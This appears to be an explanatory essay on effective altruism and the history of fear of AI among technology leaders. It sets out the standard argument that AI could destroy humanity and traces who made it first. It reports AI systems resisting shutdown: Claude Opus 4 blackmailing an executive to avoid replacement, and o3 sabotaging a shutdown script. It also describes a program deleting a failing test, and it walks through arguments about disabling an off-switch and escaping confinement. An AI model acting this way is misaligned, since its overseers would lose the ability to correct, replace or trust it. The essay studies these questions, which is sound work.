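# Effective altruism and the fear of AI among technology leaders

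## What effective altruism is and what its members say about AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It grew out of efforts against global poverty in the late 2000s and got its name in 2011. In 2026 it drew wide attention for its warning that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity.

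Several people who build or fund advanced AI give the same warning. In September 2026, after some of them had called for slower development, the Trump administration attacked the effective altruism (EA) movement. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, placed EA-linked organisations in a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). Such attacks suggest that the leaders' fear came from effective altruists. One can check this historical claim person by person. Whether the fear is justified is a separate question, since a belief can originate in a small, peculiar movement and still be true.

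### How the movement formed

GiveWell is the oldest of the movement's main organisations. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, founded it in 2007 because few charities could tell them what a given donation achieved. GiveWell's staff study the evidence and recommend a short list of charities, most of which use bednets, malaria medicine, vitamin A and vaccines to prevent deaths among young children in poor countries.

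Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, reached a similar conclusion through ethics. In 2009 they founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities they can find.

Effective altruism draws on an argument that Peter Singer, an Australian moral philosopher, made in 1972. A passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and can save the child, but doing so will ruin a pair of shoes. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by must wade in. Singer drew a general principle from this case: if people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. He added that the duty is just as strong when the person in need is far away or when many others could help. By this reasoning, someone who can afford bednets has the same duty to a child at risk of malaria on another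 continent as the passer-by has to the child in the pond. Singer writes in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) that this thought experiment helped inspire the Oxford students who started the movement.

The principle is very demanding, because after each donation there is another child to save, and the argument applies again until the giver is close to poverty. Many philosophers take that as a reason to reject it. The 10% pledge avoids the problem by fixing the share to give, and many effective altruists hold only that whatever people decide to give, they should give where it does the most good.

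In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and is named after the number of hours in an average working life. That October MacAskill emailed its team to say they needed a word for people who lived this way. The current term was "do-gooder", "and it sucks", he wrote, according to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023). More than a dozen people tried combining "effective", "efficient" and "rational" with "altruism" and its synonyms. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours were about to set up a joint parent body, which was named the Centre for Effective Altruism after a vote.

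The Centre runs conferences and supports local groups, but it does not direct the movement, which has no leader or official spokesperson. Any statement of what "EA believes" about AI therefore needs to cite a survey or a named person.

### How effective altruists choose causes

Effective altruists treat the choice of cause as the decision that matters most, whereas most donors begin with a cause they already care about. They call the process of choosing "cause prioritization". *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) defines this as research into which causes offer the most benefit "given marginal investment", meaning the benefit of the next dollar, regardless of what earlier dollars achieved.

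They judge a cause by its scale, its neglectedness and its tractability. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, puts these as everyday questions: how many people does this help, is anyone else already working on it, and does it work when you test it? The three fit together as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

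The first factor is scale, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. For example, the world might spend $10 billion a year on a disease that kills a million people annually, and $10 million on another that kills 100,000. If 1% more money would prevent 0.1% of the deaths from either disease, that 1% would cost $100 million and save 1,000 lives for the bigger disease, or $100,000 a life. For the smaller one it would cost $100,000 and save 100 lives, or $1,000 a life. Each extra dollar would save a hundred times as many lives if spent on the smaller disease, purely because that disease receives so little money for its size.

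Tractability, the middle factor, is the weak point. Researchers can test bednets in a trial but can't do the same for preventing human extinction, so the tractability of such problems is a matter of judgment, and the result can change greatly with that judgment. A cause may also be neglected because experienced people looked at it and saw nothing useful to do. These doubts apply strongly to AI, which some effective altruists took up because of the same calculation, often together with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

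### Rationalists and transhumanists

Two older currents run close to EA, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

The rationalists are the online and Bay Area community that grew around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and LessWrong, the site he started in 2009. They want to reason better by noticing their own biases, putting probabilities on their beliefs and revising them as evidence comes in. These aims don't commit anyone to giving money away. Yudkowsky was writing about dangerous AI years before effective altruism had a name, and his readers learned about the subject along with his advice on reasoning.

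Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits, for example by living much longer or becoming more intelligent. They were discussing superintelligent machines in the 1990s, and many looked forward to them. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil still looks forward to them.

The groups share many members. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival and shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Many effective altruists read LessWrong, and many rationalists give to EA charities. But someone can easily belong to only one group. Singer came to EA through his concern about poverty and the treatment of animals, and a person who gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities may never have heard of Yudkowsky.

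The difference matters for tracing influence mostly because of dates. Someone who learned to fear AI from Yudkowsky's essays in 2006 did not get that fear from effective altruism, which did not yet exist, even if they gave generously to EA causes ten years later.

### How many members there are, and who they are

Nobody keeps a membership list, so estimates of the movement's size depend on who is counted. Singer speaks of tens of thousands of people. *EA Survey 2019*, by Rethink Priorities, a research group within the movement, gives a more careful estimate. It uses groups of roughly known size to estimate what share of people answered the survey. For instance, the movement's online forum had about 1,522 active accounts, and 613 respondents said they belonged to it. Several such comparisons gave a response rate near 40%. Since 926 respondents were highly engaged, the survey estimates that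 there were about 2,315 highly engaged people in total. Including moderately engaged people, who answer less often, raises the estimate to about 6,500, with a plausible range from under 5,000 to 10,000.

The Centre for Effective Altruism has newer figures, though only for people who use its own programmes. Li (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, counts about 58,000 people who took at least one small step in 2025, such as viewing three pages of the Centre's website. About 10,000 of them took a larger step, such as finishing a course. The Centre regards about 4,900 of those as starting to act on EA principles, and most of them attended its main conferences. All three figures rose by about a quarter in a year, after two years of moderate decline. "Tens of thousands" is therefore a fair estimate of the people with some interest, while the committed core is a few thousand. More than 24,000 people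 appear to have given to GiveWell in 2017, but many of them probably had no other contact with the movement.

The movement's 2024 survey drew 2,078 respondents. Their average age was 32.4; 68.8% were men and 26.3% women, and three quarters were white. Some 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 4.5% on the right, and 7.3% called themselves libertarians. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites several of these figures to explain why the movement makes a convenient political target. The respondents were volunteers, however, and less involved members probably answered less often.

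### The claim about AI

Companies may build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, before anyone knows how to control its goals. If its goals conflicted with human interests, it could take power from people and, in the worst case, kill everyone.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Singer explains "misaligned" as tending to want to destroy humanity, which is too narrow. A coding program that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is also misaligned, even though it isn't trying to harm anyone.

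An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Clatterbuck distinguishes it from a global catastrophic risk, which threatens serious harm to people across the world but not necessarily extinction. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if civilisation never recovered.

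Pessimists here are people who think advanced AI carries a substantial risk of destroying humanity; their opponents call them "doomers". Not all effective altruists are pessimists. In the 2024 survey, about 70% of respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about 70% said the same of global health and poverty. More involved members tended to rate AI higher. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that global health has received much more money for many years.

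These ratings concern priorities rather than forecasts, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may well want to work on nothing else. Olvera, a member since about 2017, describes those who think AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity as a loud minority, and reports that most of the people Olvera knows in AI safety work on narrower problems such as cybersecurity, computer chips and nuclear risk. This is a defender's impression, based on acquaintances, but members' opinions certainly vary. Singer thinks that AI can go well and writes that he is "not an AI doomer", and MacAskill was disappointed by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most pessimistic case.

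### What would show that effective altruism shaped a leader's worry

Effective altruists influenced a leader if, without them, the leader would have worried less about AI, started worrying later, or responded differently. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers have to infer it from the record the leader left.

If a founder was already warning about AI in 2005, effective altruism (EA) did not start that worry, but a later warning does not prove that the movement influenced the founder. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP in an article republished by eNCA that he found it "a little bit off-putting" when AI became a major EA cause and that he now thinks he was "totally wrong". The movement's concern about AI clearly came before his own, but he does not say what changed his mind, and it may have been the progress of AI itself.

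A person's own testimony is the best evidence when it is early and specific, such as naming a book or conversation and the year. It is less reliable once being known as an effective altruist can help or harm the speaker. Until 2022, the label could help people meet donors and recruits. Then Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. He had been the movement's public face, and a jury later convicted him of fraud, so executives had good reason to distance themselves. The leaders of the AI company Anthropic are a difficult case. Scribner notes that neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, his sister Daniela, has identified as an effective altruist, although *Time* magazine found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders. The AFP article reports that Dario Amodei is considered a key figure in the movement's early days. These accounts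 can all be true, since people can reject a label and keep ideas they learned from those who use it. They may also have held the ideas before they encountered the movement.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $30 million to OpenAI. (Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.) A grant mainly shows what the giver cares about. OpenAI's founders had set it up in 2015 and had already spoken publicly about the dangers of AI, so the grant cannot have caused their worry. It might still have influenced what they did next, but that claim needs its own evidence.

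Jobs and personal ties are the easiest evidence of EA's influence to find and to overrate. Daniela Amodei's husband is Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, who now works at Anthropic. The marriage gave them a way to share ideas, but it doesn't show who influenced whom. A leader who already fears AI will seek out the few people who share the fear, hire them and take their money. Or both sides may have read the same book years earlier. Olvera adds that many people now enter AI safety because they care about AI, not because of EA, so employing a safety researcher is weak evidence that a company has even a tie to EA.

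A leader's tie to effective altruism can be weak evidence that their worry about AI came from the movement. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten leaders who got their worry from effective altruists have a friend, employee or donor in the movement, and that six in ten of those who got it elsewhere do too, because the field is small. Finding such a tie multiplies the odds of influence by 9/6, or 1.5, so someone who started at 50% should move only to 60%. An old email in which a leader thanks an effective altruist for changing their mind about AI is much stronger evidence. If half of the first group had written such an email and only one in twenty of the second had, finding one would multiply the odds by ten and move the same person from 50% to about 91%.

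## The argument that machines could destroy humanity, and who made it first

The fear that machines would displace humans is older than the computer. According to a timeline of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), the English writer Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that humans were creating their own successors and urged them to destroy every machine. Butler thought the machines would win simply by improving for long enough. Four mathematicians gave more specific reasons between 1951 and 1993, and the last of them wrote 18 years before effective altruism (EA) had a name.

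### Turing, Wiener, Good and Vinge

Alan Turing, who had laid the foundations of computer science in the 1930s, spoke about the matter on a BBC radio discussion programme. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argued that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. He said people should expect them to take control at some stage. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this. *Irony with a Point*, a study of Turing's remarks, notes that he had in mind intellectuals who feared for their jobs. He did not explain how a takeover would happen or whether it would be bad.

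Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can do more than their makers put into them. He pointed to a checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat the man who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play. He feared that people would give such machines a slightly wrong purpose and notice too late, because machines act faster than people can follow. A machine could do harm this way without malice or even much intelligence. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum output, the owner may go bankrupt making unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that had learned war from war games might win by the games' scoring even as the country was lost.

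I. J. Good, a statincian who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of runaway improvement. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave humans far behind. People would then never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat observes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote Good usually drop that condition. They also drop the first sentence of Good's paper, where he wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early.

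Good grew less hopeful. By 1970 he had seen that people couldn't count on switching the machine off. The machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. In 1998, in a biographical note for an award, he wrote that "survival" in his first sentence should probably read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from holding back. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat found it only after Good's death, so it can't have influenced others who were reaching the same view around that time.

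Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, complained that Good had not followed his idea to its most disturbing consequences. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA symposium, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and listed human extinction among the possible results. Vinge considered and rejected two safeguards. He argued that confinement would fail because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually find some "helpful advice" that got it released. Built-in rules would fail because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would build dangerous machines without them.

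### From a mailing list to Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Transhumanists took up these ideas on the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. Its members hoped to abolish disease and even death, and they saw superintelligence as a way to achieve this. Muehlhauser writes that many ideas Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky later published came up there first. But the early messages were private by agreement, so outsiders can't establish who thought of what.

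Bostrom joined the list in 1996 as a graduate student in London. According to Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), he argued in a paper from that decade that people would build superior artificial intellects whether or not anyone could guarantee their safety. He introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002. Khatchadourian credits him less with original ideas than with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of thought.

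Yudkowsky, another member of the list, at first saw no risk in superintelligence. In 2000, aged 20, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to hasten its arrival. He believed that a mind much more intelligent than ours would understand morality better than we do and would act on it.

In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls how he began to doubt his case for building a superintelligence. He had argued that if life has any meaning, a superintelligence would find it and do what is right. Then it occurred to him that some people might want an AI to do particular things, "such as not kill them", even if life has no meaning. He could have dismissed this concern, since if nothing is right, it isn't wrong to ignore what people want. But people with such wishes, presumably including Brian Atkins, who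 was funding the project, would then have a reason to oppose it. So Yudkowsky set out to design a fallback morality.

He thought of this as a small repair, but it meant he had to work out how a programmer would put a moral goal into a machine, instead of leaving that job to the machine's intelligence. The change took years. In 2001 he was still calling "Friendly AI" a contingency plan and wanted to start programming as soon as the institute had the money. Around the end of 2002 he finally decided that he didn't know how to build such a machine safely and had to stop.

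Yudkowsky's story is good evidence of where the worry came from, because it is specific and embarrasses him. He told it years later, as a lesson in reasoning, and may have made it neater in hindsight. But he also published a long work on friendly AI in 2001, so his views did change about when he says they did. No effective altruist appears in the story, and none could have, since GiveWell was founded seven years after the events he describes.

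In 2006 Yudkowsky began writing essays, for long stretches almost daily, on a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The essays became the core of LessWrong in 2009. He often combined advice on reasoning with warnings about AI in the same essay. For example, he uses the story of his own error to teach readers to follow up small doubts and to warn them that a superintelligence need not be moral.

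Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He argued that making AI safe would take longer than making it powerful, so a group that insisted on safety first would lose the race and change nothing. Yudkowsky replied that "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI," meaning that engineers cannot add safety as a separate part.

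Effective altruists came to this work later, as readers, staff and donors. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI millions of dollars well over a decade after Yudkowsky's reversal. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then describes EA as a heavy influence on its course. Of the texts that make up the standard argument, only Bostrom's statements of 2012 and 2014 appeared after the movement had its name, and he had been working on the subject since the 1990s.

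### The argument begins with an intelligence explosion

The standard argument has five steps. Two of them, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, are mainly conceptual. The other three are empirical questions: whether AI will improve explosively, how hard it is to give it the right goals, and whether it could defeat humanity.

Wiener's factory can illustrate all five, though he did not take the example this far. Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of making bottles, with the single goal of producing as many as possible. (Bostrom's better-known version uses paperclips.) The system is good at engineering, so it improves its own software as well as the production line. The new version is better at engineering and repeats the process.

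Whether self-improvement becomes explosive depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose the system takes a year to double its ability. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the times add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, and ability reaches its physical limit within two years. If each takes twice as long instead, the third doubling arrives in year 7 and the fourth in year 15. Good's argument shows that the loop exists, but not which of these two series it would follow.

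Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on their blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. Hanson expects machines to beat people at nearly all mental tasks eventually. But in a 2014 post quoted in the wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he doubts there will be a "local explosion", in which a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources goes from weak to dominant in a matter of weeks. New technology usually comes from many places and spreads. A fair reply is that the danger doesn't require a single project or a matter of weeks, since a worldwide acceleration over several years would also leave people little time. Still, several years and many rival systems would give people more chances to notice a mistake and correct it than a local explosion would.

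When leading AI researchers discussed the possibility of an intelligence explosion at a 2009 meeting in Asilomar, California, most were sceptical. In 2015 Khatchadourian could still write that no programmer had produced code that substantially improved itself, but that is now out of date. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a programming agent built on its Gemini models, had sped up one component of Gemini's training by 23%, cutting total training time by 1%. AI models now also write much of the code at the companies that make them. AI is therefore already helping to improve AI, but the AlphaEvolve result was a single gain, and an explosion needs gains that keep coming faster than the remaining problems get harder.

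### The orthogonality thesis

Even if the factory's system became a superintelligence, it might go on making endless bottles. According to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal. The system may understand that humans consider its goal absurd and still pursue it, just as a historian can understand a religion without joining it.

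The young Yudkowsky would have rejected the thesis. He thought that a sufficiently intelligent mind discovers what is right and acts on it, and some moral philosophers still hold a similar view. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a sharper objection in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), arguing that the case for doom uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say the system needs general intelligence to outwit humanity at everything, and that this includes the ability to reflect on goals, but that it would stay fixed on bottles only if its intelligence were limited to the narrower skill of choosing means. A defender can answer that being able to reflect on a goal does not give the system a reason to drop it. The system must judge whether to keep making bottles by some standard, and the standard it has is the number of bottles.

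I think the defender is right about what is possible. But the thesis doesn't establish which goals are likely, and an AI trained on human writing might pick up human values from it. In a paper published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues tested how stable such values are. They retrained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. When they asked it questions unrelated to code, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, and about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were harmful in this or a similar way. A small change in training had shifted the model's apparent values but left most of its abilities intact, as the thesis would lead one to expect. However, the original model did not give such answers, so ordinary training had produced something much better than a random goal.

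### Instrumental convergence

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an indifferent superintelligence would not keep to its factory, where it might be harmless, because whatever a system's goal is, it will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged, becomes more capable and gains resources. Bostrom generalised this in his 2012 paper as instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Good's machine that protects its own power supply is an earlier instance, and Muehlhauser finds another in *The Adolescence of P-1*, a 1977 novel about a computer program that gathers resources and fakes its own death.

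Suppose an AI system running a factory can make a million bottles this year, but there is a 10% chance that the owner will switch it off before it starts. If it does nothing, its expected output is 900,000 bottles. If it first disables the switch, which takes the time needed to make 1,000 bottles, its expected output is 999,000. A system whose only goal is to make bottles will therefore disable the switch. The same reasoning applies if its goal is to cure cancer.

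The calculation assumes a system that ranks all its options by a single score and consistently picks the highest. Real AI models may be nothing like that. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, measured how much of models' error was systematic and how much varied between attempts. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the varying share became. A system that fails erratically can cause accidents, but it is poorly suited to pursuing power over a long period. Engineers could also give systems limited tasks and forbid certain methods. The best reply is Vinge's commercial argument that customers pay for systems that pursue a goal for a long time without supervision, so companies work to make them more consistent.

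In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic had models manage a fictional company's email. The models learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace them and that he was having an affair. In one version, Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and models from other companies often did the same. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the figure doesn't indicate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

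Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that a script would soon shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then repeated the test with a clearer instruction that the shutdown took priority over the maths, and the sabotage stopped. This suggests that the models were mostly confused about which instruction took priority, although Palisade later found that several newer models still sometimes interfered. The behaviour Omohundro predicted does occur, but it depends much more on the wording of the instructions than a settled drive to survive would.

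### Specifying the right values

Refining the goal does not solve the problem. Human values contain many conditions that nobody states because everyone shares them, and a powerful optimiser will exploit whichever ones are missing from its goal. If the owner tells the system to make only bottles that people buy, it could buy them itself through another company or manipulate people into buying them. If the owner forbids both, there will be a third way that nobody thought of. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots ordered to guard people from harm end up controlling every part of life and lobotomising those who resist.

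Modern AI has weakened this step more than any other. Yudkowsky and Bostrom worked it out when people expected programmers to write a machine's goals by hand. Companies now train language models on vast amounts of human writing, and these models can explain why the owner didn't want a mountain of unsold bottles without anyone listing the unstated conditions. Pessimists reply that knowing what people mean is different from acting on it. Training rewards behaviour that looks good to whoever is checking, and a system can satisfy the checker in ways its makers never intended, like a coding program that deletes a failing test. Checking also gets harder as the work goes beyond what people understand. Today's well-behaved models are therefore evidence of progress, but only on tasks that humans can still judge.

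Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that AI could still be dangerous even if engineers solved the technical problem and every system did exactly what its firm required. In his scenario, firms compete in a market with few rules, and those that grow fastest survive. What a firm can reinvest is its output minus wages, payments to owners, depreciation and taxes, so competition favours firms that push each of these deductions towards zero. In the end, firms need not pay workers or shareholders anything. Pueyo assumes extremely weak governments, and the scenario depends mostly on that assumption. His argument leaves the technical danger in place and adds a political one.

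### From a wrong goal to extinction

If all the earlier steps hold, the factory's system is far more capable than people, aims only to make bottles, and gains by taking control of energy, land and raw materials. People use those things too and might switch the system off, so it could destroy them without hating them, much as road builders destroy an anthill in their path.

Many people who accept the earlier steps of the argument still doubt the last one, because intelligence is not the same as power. A brilliant system has to act through factories, bank accounts and human helpers, experiments take time however fast one thinks, and other AI systems might work for the defence. Good and Vinge answered that a machine which can persuade people needs little else at first. But Vinge's prisoner depends on guards who keep taking its advice, and Good's machine depends on an employer who lets it choose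 its own operators. These guesses about human carelessness look less far-fetched now that companies routinely give AI agents access to email, money and the internet, though that access is still far from control of the world.

The conclusion requires all five steps, so small disagreements about each one can produce a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming that the previous ones hold, gets 59% for the conclusion, while someone who gives each 50% gets 3%. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are close to certain of the conclusion, at least if companies build superintelligence with present methods. The figures also depend on one another. For example, if AI improves slowly, engineers get many more attempts at setting its goals, so a person who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion should also lower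 the later figures.

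## Jaan Tallinn and the founders of DeepMind

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build the internet-calling service Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and has since put much of his time and money into preventing human extinction. In 2010 Shane Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build AI, which Legg considered the greatest danger of the century. Tallinn's reading of Yudkowsky and the founding of DeepMind both came before October 2011, when MacAskill went looking for a name for his movement.

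### Tallinn reads Yudkowsky

Tallinn sold his Skype shares in 2005 but kept working there. In 2009 Skype's founders fought a lawsuit against the company's new investors, and since Tallinn was on the opposite side from his employer, he couldn't do much of his job for half a year. About six years later, he told the online magazine Edge that he had spent the time looking for other important things to do and had come across Yudkowsky. He was struck most by the point that powerful AI will not turn out well by default, so people have to work to make sure it does. He met Yudkowsky and began to donate.

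He had given the same account in May 2011, when he said that Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute was "the first group to bring this problem to my attention". This is very strong testimony because it is early, specific and consistent with what he said years later.

Tallinn's reasons for acting look a lot like effective altruism. He calls himself a convinced consequentialist, meaning he judges actions by their results, and he wanted to work where his own extra effort would change the most. He told Edge that inequality and global warming were important but that he couldn't make a significant difference to either, whereas hardly anyone was working on existential risk. This is effective altruism's test of scale, neglectedness and tractability in other words. As a programmer who thinks about marginal returns, Tallinn could have reached it on his own. He doesn't credit anyone in the movement with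 it, and in 2009 Giving What We Can was only just starting, as a club for giving to the poor.

Tallinn thought that his reputation as one of the people behind Skype would help as much as his money, so he restated Yudkowsky's arguments in his own words and gave talks. He liked to ask listeners whether they had children and whether they could program. He found that parents stop saying humanity may not deserve to survive once they remember that humanity includes their children. He could describe AI to programmers as a computer program, without the metaphors that mislead everyone else.

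In 2012 Tallinn co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. The Future of Life Institute, led by the physicist Max Tegmark, followed. Tallinn's model for their work was a Manhattan Project study of whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and he wanted similar studies of AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. The Centre's founders had started worrying independently of effective altruism, and Rees had published a book on threats to civilisation in 2003.

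### Tallinn argues with GiveWell

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky spoke to Tallinn by phone to help GiveWell evaluate the Singularity Institute. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, joined the call, and Karnofsky and Tallinn continued by email into June. In the published record, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn puts the chance of people dying in an AI disaster "in double digits". He compares himself to someone with a terminal disease who looks for a cure even if it is a bad time for research.

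Karnofsky thought it was like trying to design Facebook before the internet. Amodei found the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to whatever people eventually built. When Tallinn said he felt as though he were defusing a bomb, Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that what they thought of as defusing it might set it off.

Most of the emails are about an imaginary AI that Karnofsky pictured working like Google Maps. The user would state a goal, and the program would predict the outcome of every possible action and display the best plan, which the user could follow or ignore. Since it would only report, it would have no reason to seize anything. It would still be very dangerous in the hands of a greedy owner, who could ask it for superweapons, but the institute's research on friendly goals would not reduce that danger.

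Tallinn replied that anyone could turn this adviser into an agent by adding a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next step and then takes that step. Karnofsky wrote back that Google Maps doesn't drive the car unless someone connects the two, which would be "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

Tallinn's prediction was better on this point. Companies now build AI agents in roughly the way he described, by running a language model in a loop and executing what it proposes, and customers find these agents very tempting. Karnofsky was arguably right about how AI would become powerful, since today's models got there through human engineering and not because a program rewrote its own code overnight.

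Critics now cite Karnofsky and Amodei, among others, to show that effective altruists spread the fear of AI, but in the 2011 conversation they were the sceptics and Tallinn was trying to persuade them. Karnofsky said he would change his mind if someone convinced him on the substance, or if he saw a broad consensus among "people who ought to know better than I".

### Legg expects the danger and starts a company

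Legg wrote about superintelligence before he had a company. His doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), deals mostly with AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that learns to do as well as possible in almost any environment, given infinite computing power. Nobody can build AIXI, but Legg used it to study what an extremely intelligent machine would be like. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, which does not require the goals to be good. Near the end of the thesis, he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to "something approaching absolute power", a phrase that *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for lay readers, later repeated.

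Shane Legg was more specific in 2011, when a LessWrong member sent him a list of questions. By then he was running DeepMind's research. He gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity, he put the chance of extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

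Legg's fear of AI gave him a reason to build it, though much the same fear had made Yudkowsky stop. Legg argued that nobody can make a machine safe without knowing how it works. Researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, so he expected abstract work on safety to be "very shaky" until they had something concrete to study. He had also told Yudkowsky in 2008 that putting safety first meant losing the race.

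The argument has some force, since much of today's safety research consists of experiments on models that did not exist in 2011. But it justifies building systems only as capable as the research requires, and a company under commercial pressure will rarely stop there. Legg saw part of this problem and warned in the same interview that large companies and governments might start an arms race if they began to panic in secret.

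### The Singularity Summit and Peter Thiel

The Singularity Institute ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which brought AI researchers together with futurists and wealthy sympathisers. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director from 2004 to 2009, launched the conference. In those years Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, became one of the institute's main donors.

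Legg and Hassabis went to America to look for money in 2010. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, an account of Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Legg already knew the people around the Summit, took Hassabis along and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to Thiel, who became their first major investor.

Yudkowsky and Soares confirm the introduction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and list it among the effects of their institute's work that they now regard "with ambivalence or regret". They have little reason to invent it. Their institute, which existed to prevent a disastrous superintelligence, had found funding for a company that wanted to build superintelligence. Their book, published fifteen years later, calls for a halt.

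Thiel's motive seems to have been less lofty. According to LessWrong's *Book review* of the same history, he was comfortable with DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else believed in it. By late 2012 he was refusing to invest more, saying the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. An investor mainly concerned with the safety of superintelligence would have had more reason to stay as the company grew stronger. But Thiel had given money to Yudkowsky's institute, so he had at least heard the case for worrying.

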